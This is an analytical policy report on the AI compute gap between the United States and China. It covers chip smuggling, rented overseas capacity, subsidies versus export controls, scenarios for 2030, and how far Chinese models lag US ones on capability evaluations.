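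In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which tracks shipments through the chip supply chain, give a larger estimate. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million H100 equivalents. That is near the top of Epoch's range for China, but the SemiAnalysis figure also includes most of 2026.

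SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources that outsiders cannot check. Its public evidence is trade statistics, in which it finds at least $11 billion of suspicious server shipments in 2026. The statistics do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 suggests many were AI servers. An earlier analysis of trade data, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found a pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips along one route in 2024 and 2025. At the prices in Epoch's documented cases, that is roughly 130,000 to 170,000 H100 equivalents. Smuggling therefore seems to have grown, and the figure of 452,000 now looks low.

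### Computing power rented abroad

Overseas rental is the largest item in ChinaTalk's account and the hardest to measure. Zakaria added up the data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, mainly a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplied the total to account for unknown ones. The four largest US cloud companies all declined to say how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gave only lower and upper limits of 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper limit is far above other estimates and would make rented capacity several times larger than all the computing power inside China.

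Rented computing power probably made up between a fifth and a third of Chinese firms' total before the US rule of November 2026. Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research puts the share at about 30%, according to Kok and colleagues. The share is 36% based on ChinaTalk's figures and 22% based on IFP's.

Renting chips abroad was more important for training than these shares suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The distance to China should matter little, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. An engineer in Beijing can send the training text to Johor, Malaysia, once, start the run and wait for the finished weights. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training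 runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay would be a serious problem if a company split one run between Malaysia and Beijing.

Before the rule, IFP expected rented computing power to grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. It expected China's total to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over the same year. Rental would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million increase, or 43%.

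That growth now looks unlikely. Kok and colleagues report that bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Three days after the announcement, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres.

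The effect on the total depends on whether rental stops growing or disappears:

| Rental at the end of 2027 | China's total, in H100 equivalents | Change from 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million, as IFP projected | 8.8 million | +91% |
| 1 million, no growth | 7.0 million | +52% |
| None | 6.0 million | +30% |

Even the last row assumes that all the other computing power in the projection becomes available. IFP expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's computing power in 2027, or 5.7 million H100 equivalents. Rented chips account for 2.8 million of that, so the other 2.9 million would have to be inside China. This part of the projection is doubtful too, because Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 and smugglers face closer scrutiny.

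Some rental may also continue undetected. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this is probably happening, but that Chinese companies prefer other countries because US agencies have more power to collect intelligence on US soil.

### How large the gap is now

Published estimates of the compute gap range from about 5x to 16x, partly because of uncertainty about China and partly because the estimates measure different things.

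*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China 15%, a gap of 5x. The study assigned machines to countries, so it would not count a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia as Chinese. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national advantage at about 9x, but the advantage of one leading US lab over a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5x. The gap between labs is smaller because the US total is split among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and many others. IFP's estimate of 16x covers only computing power for training.

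A rough calculation shows that uncertainty about the Chinese figure alone could explain the difference between the 5x and 9x estimates. Large US cloud providers owned about 16 million H100 equivalents in the spring of 2026, according to the post on cloud rental. That is 5.7 times ChinaTalk's best estimate of 2.8 million, and the two ends of ChinaTalk's range give 3.3x and 8.9x. The 16x figure is too high to explain this way and must reflect how much of each country's computing power goes to training.

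The difference is larger still between single sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). Total computing power is a good guide to how many users a country's companies can serve, but a very large training run also needs many chips at one site or at closely linked sites.

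### Two scenarios for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, estimates how US policy could change the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent US chips through the large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then falls. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on rental, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, and the gap grows from 6x to 12x in 2027. In both scenarios, the outcome for 2030 depends on how many chips China can make. The percentages below are Chinese firms' computing power as a share of the US installed base.

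| Gap in 2030 | Weak growth in domestic chips | Strong growth in domestic chips |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with rental through US companies | 5x (20%) | 3x (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 17x (6%) | 5x (20%) |

In the first scenario, Rhodium's ratio counts some chips on both sides. A chip in Texas that ByteDance rents from an American cloud company, for example, belongs to the US installed base and is also available to a Chinese firm. If the US base were 100 chips and Chinese firms could use 20, including 10 rented in the United States, Rhodium's gap would be 5x. Counting each chip only for the company that uses it would give 90 against 20, or 4.5x.

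Strict enforcement works so quickly because rental is easy to cut off. A Chinese company can keep an H800 it bought legally in 2023 whatever Washington does, but it loses access to rented chips when the contract ends. If the gap doubles while the US base stays the same, Chinese firms have half as much computing power as they would otherwise have had. Half of IFP's projection for the end of 2027 is 4.4 million H100 equivalents, slightly less than its estimate for 2026. Rhodium and IFP may count computing power differently, but the comparison suggests that strict enforcement could delay Chinese firms' growth by about a year.

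Domestic chips matter more towards 2030, when new memory lines could be running at scale. Under strict enforcement, strong growth in domestic production would give Chinese firms 3.4 times as much computing power as weak growth (17 ÷ 5). That is the largest difference domestic production could make in this scenario, given Rhodium's assumptions about weak and strong growth. Even with strong growth, Chinese firms would have only a fifth of the US installed base, which would leave them about as far behind as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found them in 2025.

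If the US base in the table is the same size in every case, moving from weak to strong domestic production adds about 14% of that base under strict enforcement and 13% under looser controls. Moving from strict enforcement to looser controls also adds about 13% to 14%. Rented access to American chips would thus be worth about as much to Chinese firms in 2030 as a successful expansion of their own chip industry. Rhodium rounds its ratios, so the two gains could differ by several percentage points.

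The group considers both scenarios extreme and thinks a muddled outcome between them is most likely, because US officials fear Chinese retaliation and the balance of influence in the White House keeps shifting. A 17x outcome would require years of consistent enforcement, which is hard to count on after the reversals of 2025.

Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei fit the weak-growth column better. According to ServerNews, Epoch expects Huawei's chips in 2026 to have less than 4% of the total computing power of the chips Nvidia ships worldwide. Epoch expects that share to be about 1% in 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. These are shares of one year's production, while Rhodium compares all installed chips, including older ones and those of other Chinese designers. But when production grows this fast, new chips soon make up most of the total. To reach a fifth of installed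 US computing power under strict enforcement, China would need to make far more of this memory by 2030 than Epoch expects for 2028, or get much more computing power from chips that don't use it.

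## Whether subsidies can offset the export controls

In the scenario most favourable to Chinese firms, they would have only a third of US installed computing power in 2030. Subsidies could still have offset the export controls in that case, because the controls did not cause the whole gap. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), US AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese companies in 2022 and 2023, when the controls were new and easy to get around, and ten times as much in 2025. To offset the controls, subsidies would have to bring Chinese firms to where they would have been without the controls, which is probably still well behind the United States.

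### Four senses of "offset"

Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou would have bought 10,000 H200s if Washington had never restricted them. Subsidies for domestic chips could make up for the loss in four senses:

- In cost, if the company pays no more for the same amount of useful computing.
- In quantity, if it can get as much computing as the 10,000 H200s would have given it.
- In capability, if it can do the same work, including training runs that need thousands of fast chips linked together.
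- In time, if all this happens before the delay has cost it the customers or the lead that it wanted the chips for.

A subsidy can pay for chips without ensuring that enough are available or that they can be used to train large models. DeepSeek can afford 160,000 Huawei cards but has to wait for them, so for now it is limited by the number it can get. A province could install enough weak chips to match the theoretical computing power of 10,000 H200s and still have no facility capable of training a large model.

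Huawei's 950DT is better value than Nvidia's B200 at Chinese rental prices but much worse value at the price a large US cloud company pays, so cost is easy to misjudge.

The case that subsidies can offset the controls in all four senses needs five premises:

1. The state can pay.
2. Its money increases the supply of whatever is scarcest.
3. Guaranteed orders help Chinese chipmakers learn faster.
4. Larger clusters and cheap electricity make up for weaker chips.
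5. All this happens soon enough.

Equal cost requires only the first premise. Equal quantity also requires the second, and the third would help. Equal capability depends on the fourth as well.

### Whether the state can pay

On top of half-price electricity, the state would have to pay about 28,000 yuan per card per year to bring the 950DT down to the US owner's cost. Doing so for all 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would cost 42 billion yuan a year. If companies keep cards for four years and Huawei sells the same number each year, the annual bill would reach 168 billion yuan by the fourth year. That is slightly less than the direct subsidies listed companies received in 2025, so it would be expensive but possible.

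Beijing has also shown that it will spend on this scale. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in government money for chips between 2014 and 2030. The article equates this with a US CHIPS Act almost every year since 2014. That must be wrong, because $150 billion is only about three times the act's $53 billion.

Subsidies become more expensive as they succeed, since ten times as many cards would need ten times the money. Nvidia's newer chips also keep lowering the cost that Huawei has to match, and local governments have less to spend than they did before land sales fell. But the state can shift part of the cost to buyers by keeping Nvidia's chips out of China, and a busy company earns enough from a 950DT to cover that part. This premise is the soundest of the five.

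### Whether money reaches the scarcest link

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's AI chip production most. Rhodium Group estimates that SMIC could make enough processor dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 even with very poor yields and only a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity. With a 50% yield and half the capacity, it could make enough for more than 6 million. But Huawei could turn few of those extra dies into finished chips without more memory from CXMT.

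Analysts disagree about how far CXMT has got. Rhodium wrote in August 2026 that the company was aiming to mass-produce HBM3 that year but had yet to prove it could. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, says CXMT already ships the equivalent of HBM3E, the improved version that SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Even Futurum treats memory as the limiting factor. In its figures, Huawei's chip output grows 13.9-fold in nine quarters and CXMT's memory output grows 20.6-fold in eleven, which is roughly threefold a year for both. At those rates, memory would stay about as scarce relative to processors as it is now.

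There is good evidence that money can buy production capacity. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers have expanded by buying older lithography machines that the controls still allow. Sales by the five largest Chinese toolmakers also grew at an annual rate of 36% in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while the Chinese sales of the five leading foreign suppliers shrank by 3% a year, according to Rhodium. Foreign companies still had about three quarters of the market. If both trends continued across the market, Chinese toolmakers would catch up in a little over three years.

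But the US government can respond by restricting more machines. Fedasiuk and Torres want it to decide which lithography machines to restrict based on what they can print rather than what the buyer declares, and to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China. In August, the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to withhold maintenance and spare parts. Without them, the subsidized machines would gradually wear out, so the benefit of spending on foreign tools depends on whether the US and its allies impose these restrictions.

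The memory maker YMTC's experience suggests that a Chinese company can sometimes survive US export controls. The US put YMTC on the Entity List in 2022, and it turned to Chinese toolmakers, which now reportedly supply more than half of its machines. By early 2026 it had 13% of the world market for NAND, the memory used for storage. But NAND is a favourable case, because making it depends mainly on etching and depositing layers, which Chinese tools do fairly well, and much less on advanced lithography. Making HBM also involves a lot of etching and stacking, so subsidies are more likely to relieve the memory shortage than to give SMIC a process as good as TSMC's.

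It is also unclear how much of this growth is due to subsidies. A worldwide memory shortage has raised CXMT's revenue, and the company listed on the stock market in July 2026. Revenue from high prices and money from private investors may be funding much of the expansion.

### Whether guaranteed orders speed up learning

Supporters of state direction argue that a protected market gives Chinese chip factories the practice they need to improve their yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Engineers raise yield by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the process. If 35% of the dies work and the engineers halve the density of defects, the yield rises to 59%, which means about two thirds more working dies from the same number of wafers.

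However, engineers learn by running wafers, and more orders do not add wafers when the factory is full. SMIC and Huawei already have more orders than they can fill. Guaranteed orders can still help if they lead the companies to build another production line, or a bank to lend for one, but engineers cannot learn from that line until it is running.

Research on Chinese subsidies gives another reason for doubt. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) compared the subsidies that listed Chinese companies received from 2007 to 2018 with their productivity, meaning their output from a given amount of labour and capital. Less productive companies tended to receive more money, and their productivity grew more slowly after they received it. Subsidies labelled as support for research or new equipment did no better. According to SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth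 in China?*, a summary from Stanford University, company size was the most important factor in who received direct subsidies, which grew from $4 billion in 2008 to $29 billion in 2018.

Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, studied an industrial plan that covered chips among other industries. They compared changes in the companies the plan targeted with changes in other companies, to remove trends common to both groups. The targeted companies seem to have received more innovation subsidies, but the researchers found little sign that the companies' research spending, patents or productivity rose as a result.

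These results may not apply directly to AI chips. The studies cover many industries, exclude unlisted companies such as Huawei, and mostly end before the controls on AI chips began. They also measure direct subsidies, whereas chipmakers receive much of their support as equity. More importantly, Beijing may accept low productivity if it gets a chip it could not otherwise get. Howell (2017), in *Picking 'winners' in China*, found that subsidies in high-technology industries promoted innovation but made companies perform worse economically. Subsidies might therefore offset the controls' effect on the quantity or capability of China's chips, though at a higher cost.

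The effect of subsidies may also depend on the conditions attached to them. In a brief published by the Cato Institute, three economists who studied Chinese shipbuilding note that successful industrial policies in East Asia often made support conditional on performance, while Latin American governments had no way to drop companies that failed. China has several AI chip designers competing for the same buyers, which gives officials a way to compare them. But it has only one leading foundry and one leading HBM maker, and those are the companies whose learning matters most.

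### Whether more chips and electricity make up for weaker chips

Electricity will probably not hold China back. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres with US hardware, more than twice the projected US capacity. Much of that power could come from coal plants that now run less than half the time. Huawei's system built from 910C chips uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing, so with Huawei's system the same power would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with US hardware. Rhodium considers that enough to match the United States.

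Making up for weaker chips takes more of them, and China is short of chips. The Hudson Institute, a US think tank, puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the computing power of Huawei's best in mid-2026 and says the ratio could reach 17 in 2027. At that ratio, matching 10,000 Nvidia chips would take 170,000 Huawei chips, more than DeepSeek's whole order. Cheap electricity helps China run the chips it has, but relying on larger clusters makes the shortage worse.

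Very large clusters also fail more often. For illustration, if each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every four hours, and one of 80,000 about every half hour. Engineers can limit the damage by frequently saving the state of a training run and keeping spare machines ready, but both take time and hardware away from training.

The premise that larger clusters of domestic chips can make up for the export controls is doubtful for training but much stronger for inference, where one failure affects few users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest US models used 800 billion parameters, or weights, for each word they produced, and that Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked the computing power to train anything that large. If larger clusters of domestic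 chips could already close that gap, DeepSeek would have had a strong reason to build one.

### What counts as soon enough

Futurum argues that China's memory makers are one product cycle behind, not a decade, and expects the industry's move from HBM4 to HBM5 in 2028 to give them a natural chance to catch up. But a cycle lasts about two years, and foreign companies will have advanced by the time it ends. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that slowing China is only half of the US strategy, and that Washington is also trying to expand its own computing power. Customers of a Chinese factory can therefore fall further behind even if the factory meets its schedule.

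Whether that matters depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would build their own successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe US companies have a short window in which their lead in computing could become decisive. Jensen Huang and others see recursive self-improvement as another ordinary step in AI development. If Anthropic is right and the window closes in 2028, Chinese memory lines that reach full output in 2029 will be too late to counter that lead. If Huang is right, catching up in the 2030s could still be very valuable.

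Delays in getting computing power also harm some users more than others. A hospital that wants software to read scans loses little if it gets enough computing power in 2030 instead of 2027, but the same delay could put a start-up out of business if it is competing to have the best model this year. Subsidies are therefore much more likely to offset the controls for ordinary uses of AI than for companies at the frontier.

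### If every subsidy doubled tomorrow

If Beijing doubled every chip subsidy at the start of 2027, cost would not be the main obstacle. Doubling the third phase of the Big Fund, for example, would add an average of about 23 billion yuan a year over its 15-year life, less than the 30 billion yuan Tencent had planned to spend on Nvidia in 2027.

| Doubled subsidy | Effect after one year | Effect after five years |
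|---|---|---|
| Big Fund investment | New building sites and orders for machines, but few extra chips | More memory and wafer lines, if foreign suppliers may still sell and service the machines |
| Tax relief for research | Higher profits for designers that already make a profit | Better designs, within the limits of SMIC's process |
| Electricity discounts | Free power where the discount is now half, but no extra chips | Old cards stay in use longer |
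| Computing vouchers | Some start-ups outbid other users | Slightly higher demand for domestic computing |
| Price advantage in government tenders | A domestic bid can beat a foreign one that is 40% cheaper, up from 20% | More reliable sales for domestic suppliers |

Subsidies would barely change the number of chips Chinese companies have after one year, because new production lines for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) take longer than that to build. Faster improvements in packaging yield might add a few per cent. Subsidies would mainly raise prices and change which companies get chips first.

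Larger subsidies could raise output substantially after five years, but doubling them would probably not double output. Chipmakers would compete for the same engineers and machines, so part of the extra money would go into higher wages and prices. On CFR's figures, even doubling Huawei's 2027 production would raise its total computing power only from about 2% of Nvidia's to about 4%.

Loosening China's import rules would work much faster than subsidies. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much computing power as all the domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count, and Beijing could let them in at no cost to the state.

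### Foundries, ships, solar panels and electric cars

China's industrial subsidies have produced both expensive failures and industries that now lead the world. The Hongxin foundry in Wuhan is among the best-known failures. In late 2017 its founders planned, with the city's support, to spend 128 billion yuan on making 14- and 7-nanometre chips. In 2019 a court froze the use of the factory's land over a contractor's dispute, and by the summer of 2020 the project was 112.3 billion yuan short of funding. The district government took it over, and Hongxin dismissed all its employees in March 2021. It was one of six multibillion-dollar Chinese chip projects that failed between 2019 and 2021.

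Hongxin's failure is limited evidence against subsidies. Most of the 128 billion yuan never arrived, so the project shows little about what that sum could have achieved. It also did not complete its environmental review and other steps needed to qualify for national support. Its failure is better evidence that local governments judge chip companies poorly and that an announced investment may never become a factory.

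Chinese shipbuilders did receive their subsidies. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) used data on individual companies from 1998 to 2014 to model how shipyards decide to open, invest, produce and close. They then used the model to estimate what would have happened without the subsidies. Much of the support was hidden, so they inferred its size from the companies' behaviour, as they explain in *Industrial Policy*.

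According to the economists' summary, which FastBull reposted, the policy raised investment in Chinese shipbuilding by 140%, more than doubled the rate at which new companies entered, and increased China's share of the world market by more than 40%. But the gains were much smaller than the cost. Subsidies for production and investment during a boom returned 38% of what the government spent. The same subsidies would have returned 70% during a downturn, and directing them to the most productive companies would have returned 71%.

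Subsidies for new shipyards were especially wasteful. On the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Panle Barwick explained that free land for anyone who wanted to set up a shipyard attracted inefficient companies. Chip subsidies carry similar risks, because booming demand for AI chips puts them at the more expensive point in the cycle and more than 2,000 guidance funds are looking for companies to support. Beijing may still consider the money well spent, because these returns exclude any value it places on independence from foreign suppliers.

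Supporters of the chip policy like to point to solar panels and electric cars as successes. Chinese car sales can now grow very quickly where governments allow it. Peter Harrell told a US House committee in September 2026 that Chinese internet-connected cars had gone from a few per cent of new sales to 20–25% in Europe and other open markets within 18 to 24 months (*Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP's Industrial Policy*).

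China's electric vehicle and solar industries did not have to develop under export controls like those on chips. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how Tesla helped build up Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors, and cites a report that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees had moved to Chinese rivals. Chinese solar companies could buy foreign machines while they learned to make their own. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC cannot buy EUV lithography machines, and Nvidia is not going to open a chip factory in Shanghai and build up Chinese suppliers as Tesla did.

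AI chips also differ from solar panels and cars in how far a lower price can make up for weaker performance. A cheap solar panel that is slightly less efficient than the best one can still sell well, because the buyer can install a few more. A car buyer may accept less range for a lower price. Chip buyers can make the same trade-off for many AI uses, including ordinary inference, but a lab trying to train the world's best model is competing with labs that use the best chips.

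A closer precedent is the production of older kinds of chips, used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. Chinese factories supplied about 17% of the world's output of these chips in 2015 and 40% in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. Subsidies helped, but the equipment needed to make the chips was also widely available. That suggests China could produce AI chips in very large numbers if its toolmakers learned to build the equipment it lacks, but it gives little indication of how soon they will.

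### The costs of forced buying

Being forced to buy domestic chips slows AI developers down. If a domestic chip does 37% of the work of the Nvidia chip it replaces, an experiment that would have taken ten days takes 27 on the same number of chips. The state can refund the extra rent and electricity, but the researchers still lose 17 days. Their engineers also spend time porting code to the domestic chips instead of working on the model.

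Protected suppliers have less reason to listen to their customers. In a free market, a lab unhappy with Huawei's software could buy from Nvidia instead. When the lab cannot buy elsewhere and Huawei has a year's worth of other buyers waiting, complaints have less effect. Competition between Chinese designers should reduce this problem once supply catches up with demand, but for now forced buying gives even a weak product a good chance of selling.

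Waste from the subsidies may take longer to appear. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's capacity for older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. Some of that growth replaced imports, but companies also added capacity because they had access to the technology and the money. AI chips, by contrast, are in severe shortage in 2026. If every province builds computing centres and every chip designer gets its own fund, China could later have idle chips of types that few developers want.

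Some forced buying may help later, because developers who have to use Huawei's software improve it for others. Whether the present drawbacks are worth accepting depends on domestic chips becoming good enough that companies would choose them freely. Beijing could test this by gradually letting in more H200s and seeing which companies still bought from Huawei.

### Whether the controls have backfired

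Critics argue that the controls are strengthening the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. In one version of this argument, published in Tech Policy Press, the controls convinced Chinese officials and companies that self-sufficiency had become necessary. Some Huawei executives have acknowledged that US policy played a part.

There is decent evidence that the controls changed how companies behave. *Which Chokepoint Wins in a Game of Geoeconomic Top Trumps?* (Columbia Business School, 2026) summarises research that Jesse Schreger, an economist at Columbia University, discussed with the Financial Times. According to the summary, Chinese companies facing such restrictions become significantly more likely to switch suppliers and invest in domestic alternatives.

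Jin and colleagues found that software developers also copied open-source language-model projects associated with China more often, in order to modify them, around major US policy announcements. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. Because the study compared two countries, a worldwide surge of interest in AI cannot explain the difference. New Chinese models or Beijing's own promotion of open-source software could explain part of it, so the figures show an association with the controls but may not measure their effect.

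TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (September 2026) makes a stronger claim. It relies on a South China Morning Post story about Morgan Stanley's analysis of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. In that analysis, about a fifth of the companies listing in 2026 were working on technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers, up from less than a tenth in 2022. The share contributing to self-sufficiency more broadly rose from 41% to about 60%.

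These figures do not support the headline. They count companies by what they are trying to make, so a company that sells no working lithography parts counts as much as one that has replaced ASML. Regulators may also have become more willing to approve listings by chip companies. Morgan Stanley identified 21 companies in 2026 that were working on these bottlenecks, 19 of them closely tied to chips. If 21 is a fifth of that year's listings, nearly half of the 229 companies must have listed in 2026, which is a little odd. The data are evidence that investors and founders are moving into the right areas, but they do not show whether China has removed any of the bottlenecks.

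Klement (2026) argues in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, citing a European Commission study, that the controls mainly moved profits to other countries. US chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36%, suppliers elsewhere sold more, and China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. But most of that period came before the October 2022 controls, and the share covers every kind of chip, so China could easily have gained share in cheap chips while losing it in AI chips.

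Critics also count the controls' costs to US companies as part of the backfire. Asia Society quotes 2024 New York Fed research that found the controls impose significant costs on the US firms whose technology they are supposed to protect. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, models how lost sales to China would reduce chipmakers' research budgets and jobs. Lost sales are a serious concern for toolmakers, which used to sell a great deal to China, but they seem less serious for Nvidia, which has been able to sell almost everything it can get made to other customers.

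Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, so its effort alone doesn't show that the controls backfired. Beijing set up the Big Fund in 2014. FDD (2025), a US think tank, argues that well-designed controls raise China's costs and delay its progress, giving the United States and its allies time to move ahead. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief says Chinese companies still cannot build the machines needed for the most advanced chips, even though spending on chip equipment rose more than 53% in early 2025.

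Selling more chips might not have slowed China's industry either. In November 2026 Emily Harding of CSIS said that some US policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would slow it, after Chinese companies had obtained and copied leading technology, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*. Tesla's experience in China also suggests that foreign companies can speed up their competitors by selling to a country as well as by leaving it.

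The two sides often disagree because they measure different things. The controls have clearly made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic tools and chips. In AI chips, though, Huawei's output is still falling as a share of Nvidia's, so by this measure the controls have so far set China back more than the extra effort has helped it. This could change if Chinese toolmakers keep growing at 36% a year and eventually supply machines that no foreign government can withhold. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership.

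Loosening the controls now would probably not undo their effect on Chinese policy. Huang and his allies want to sell China enough US computing power to keep it dependent, but when the US licensed the H200, Chinese officials kept most of the chips out. Critics of the controls can fairly answer that years of US restrictions made those officials so distrustful. Even so, the strategy cannot work while the Chinese government refuses to let its companies buy American chips.

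## The effect on the pace of Chinese AI development

US firms have five to 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms, depending on the estimate, yet in mid-2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. A chip shortage therefore doesn't slow progress in proportion. Its effect also depends on whether "pace" means how far the best Chinese models trail the best US models (the capability lag), how often Chinese companies release new models, or how widely people in China use AI.

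### How a chip shortage slows a developer

An AI company uses its chips to run experiments on how to train its next model, to train that model, and to serve its users.

The size of a training run depends on the model and the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is:

operations needed ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training text

A company short of chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer for a large one. Training a model that uses 40 billion weights per token (a word or part of one) on 30 trillion tokens would take about 21 days with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. With the same chips and data, a model that uses 800 billion weights per token, the size that DeepSeek's founder attributed to the largest US models, would take about 420 days. By then US developers would have released several newer models.

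A chip shortage cuts experiments by a larger proportion than it cuts total computing power. A company with 10,000 chips might use 6,000 to serve users, 3,000 for its main training run and 1,000 for experiments. If it lost 500 chips and took them all from experiments, it could run only half as many. Its next model might then appear on time but be worse than it could have been, because the engineers tested fewer ideas.

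Having too little computing capacity to serve users mostly affects how widely people use AI. A company in this position can raise prices, limit each user's usage or offer a smaller model. It can also take chips from training, in which case demand for its current products delays its next model.

### How far the best Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best US models on this index by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

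In 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged closed models by an average of four months since January. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese and US models, because almost all leading Chinese models are open and the best US models are closed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks, including software engineering, mathematics and cyber security, and put it about eight months behind. It treated the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is:

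probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were roughly 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

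In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched US models that were only about two months old. CAISI's result is the better guide because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some tasks that were not public, whereas DeepSeek chose the tests it used. As a US agency, however, CAISI may also have an interest in the outcome.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), it found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer for long, multi-step attacks.

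| Evaluator | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best US and Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best closed and open models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | The same, on tests DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Closed and open models, cyber skills only | 4–7 months |

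### Why the estimates differ

Companies release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three solutions: use the US model with the nearest higher score, use the one with the nearest lower score, or fit smooth trend lines and compare those.

Suppose the best Chinese model scores 150 today, a US model scored 149 ten months ago, and the next US model scored 153 six months ago. The lag is ten months if measured from the weaker US model, six if measured from the stronger one, and about nine if US progress between them was steady. For its 2023–2025 figure, Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leading US model was no better than the Chinese one, which would give six months here.

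This may partly explain why Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is so low. The average gap between open and closed models was eight points, and Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is about seven months of progress, not four.

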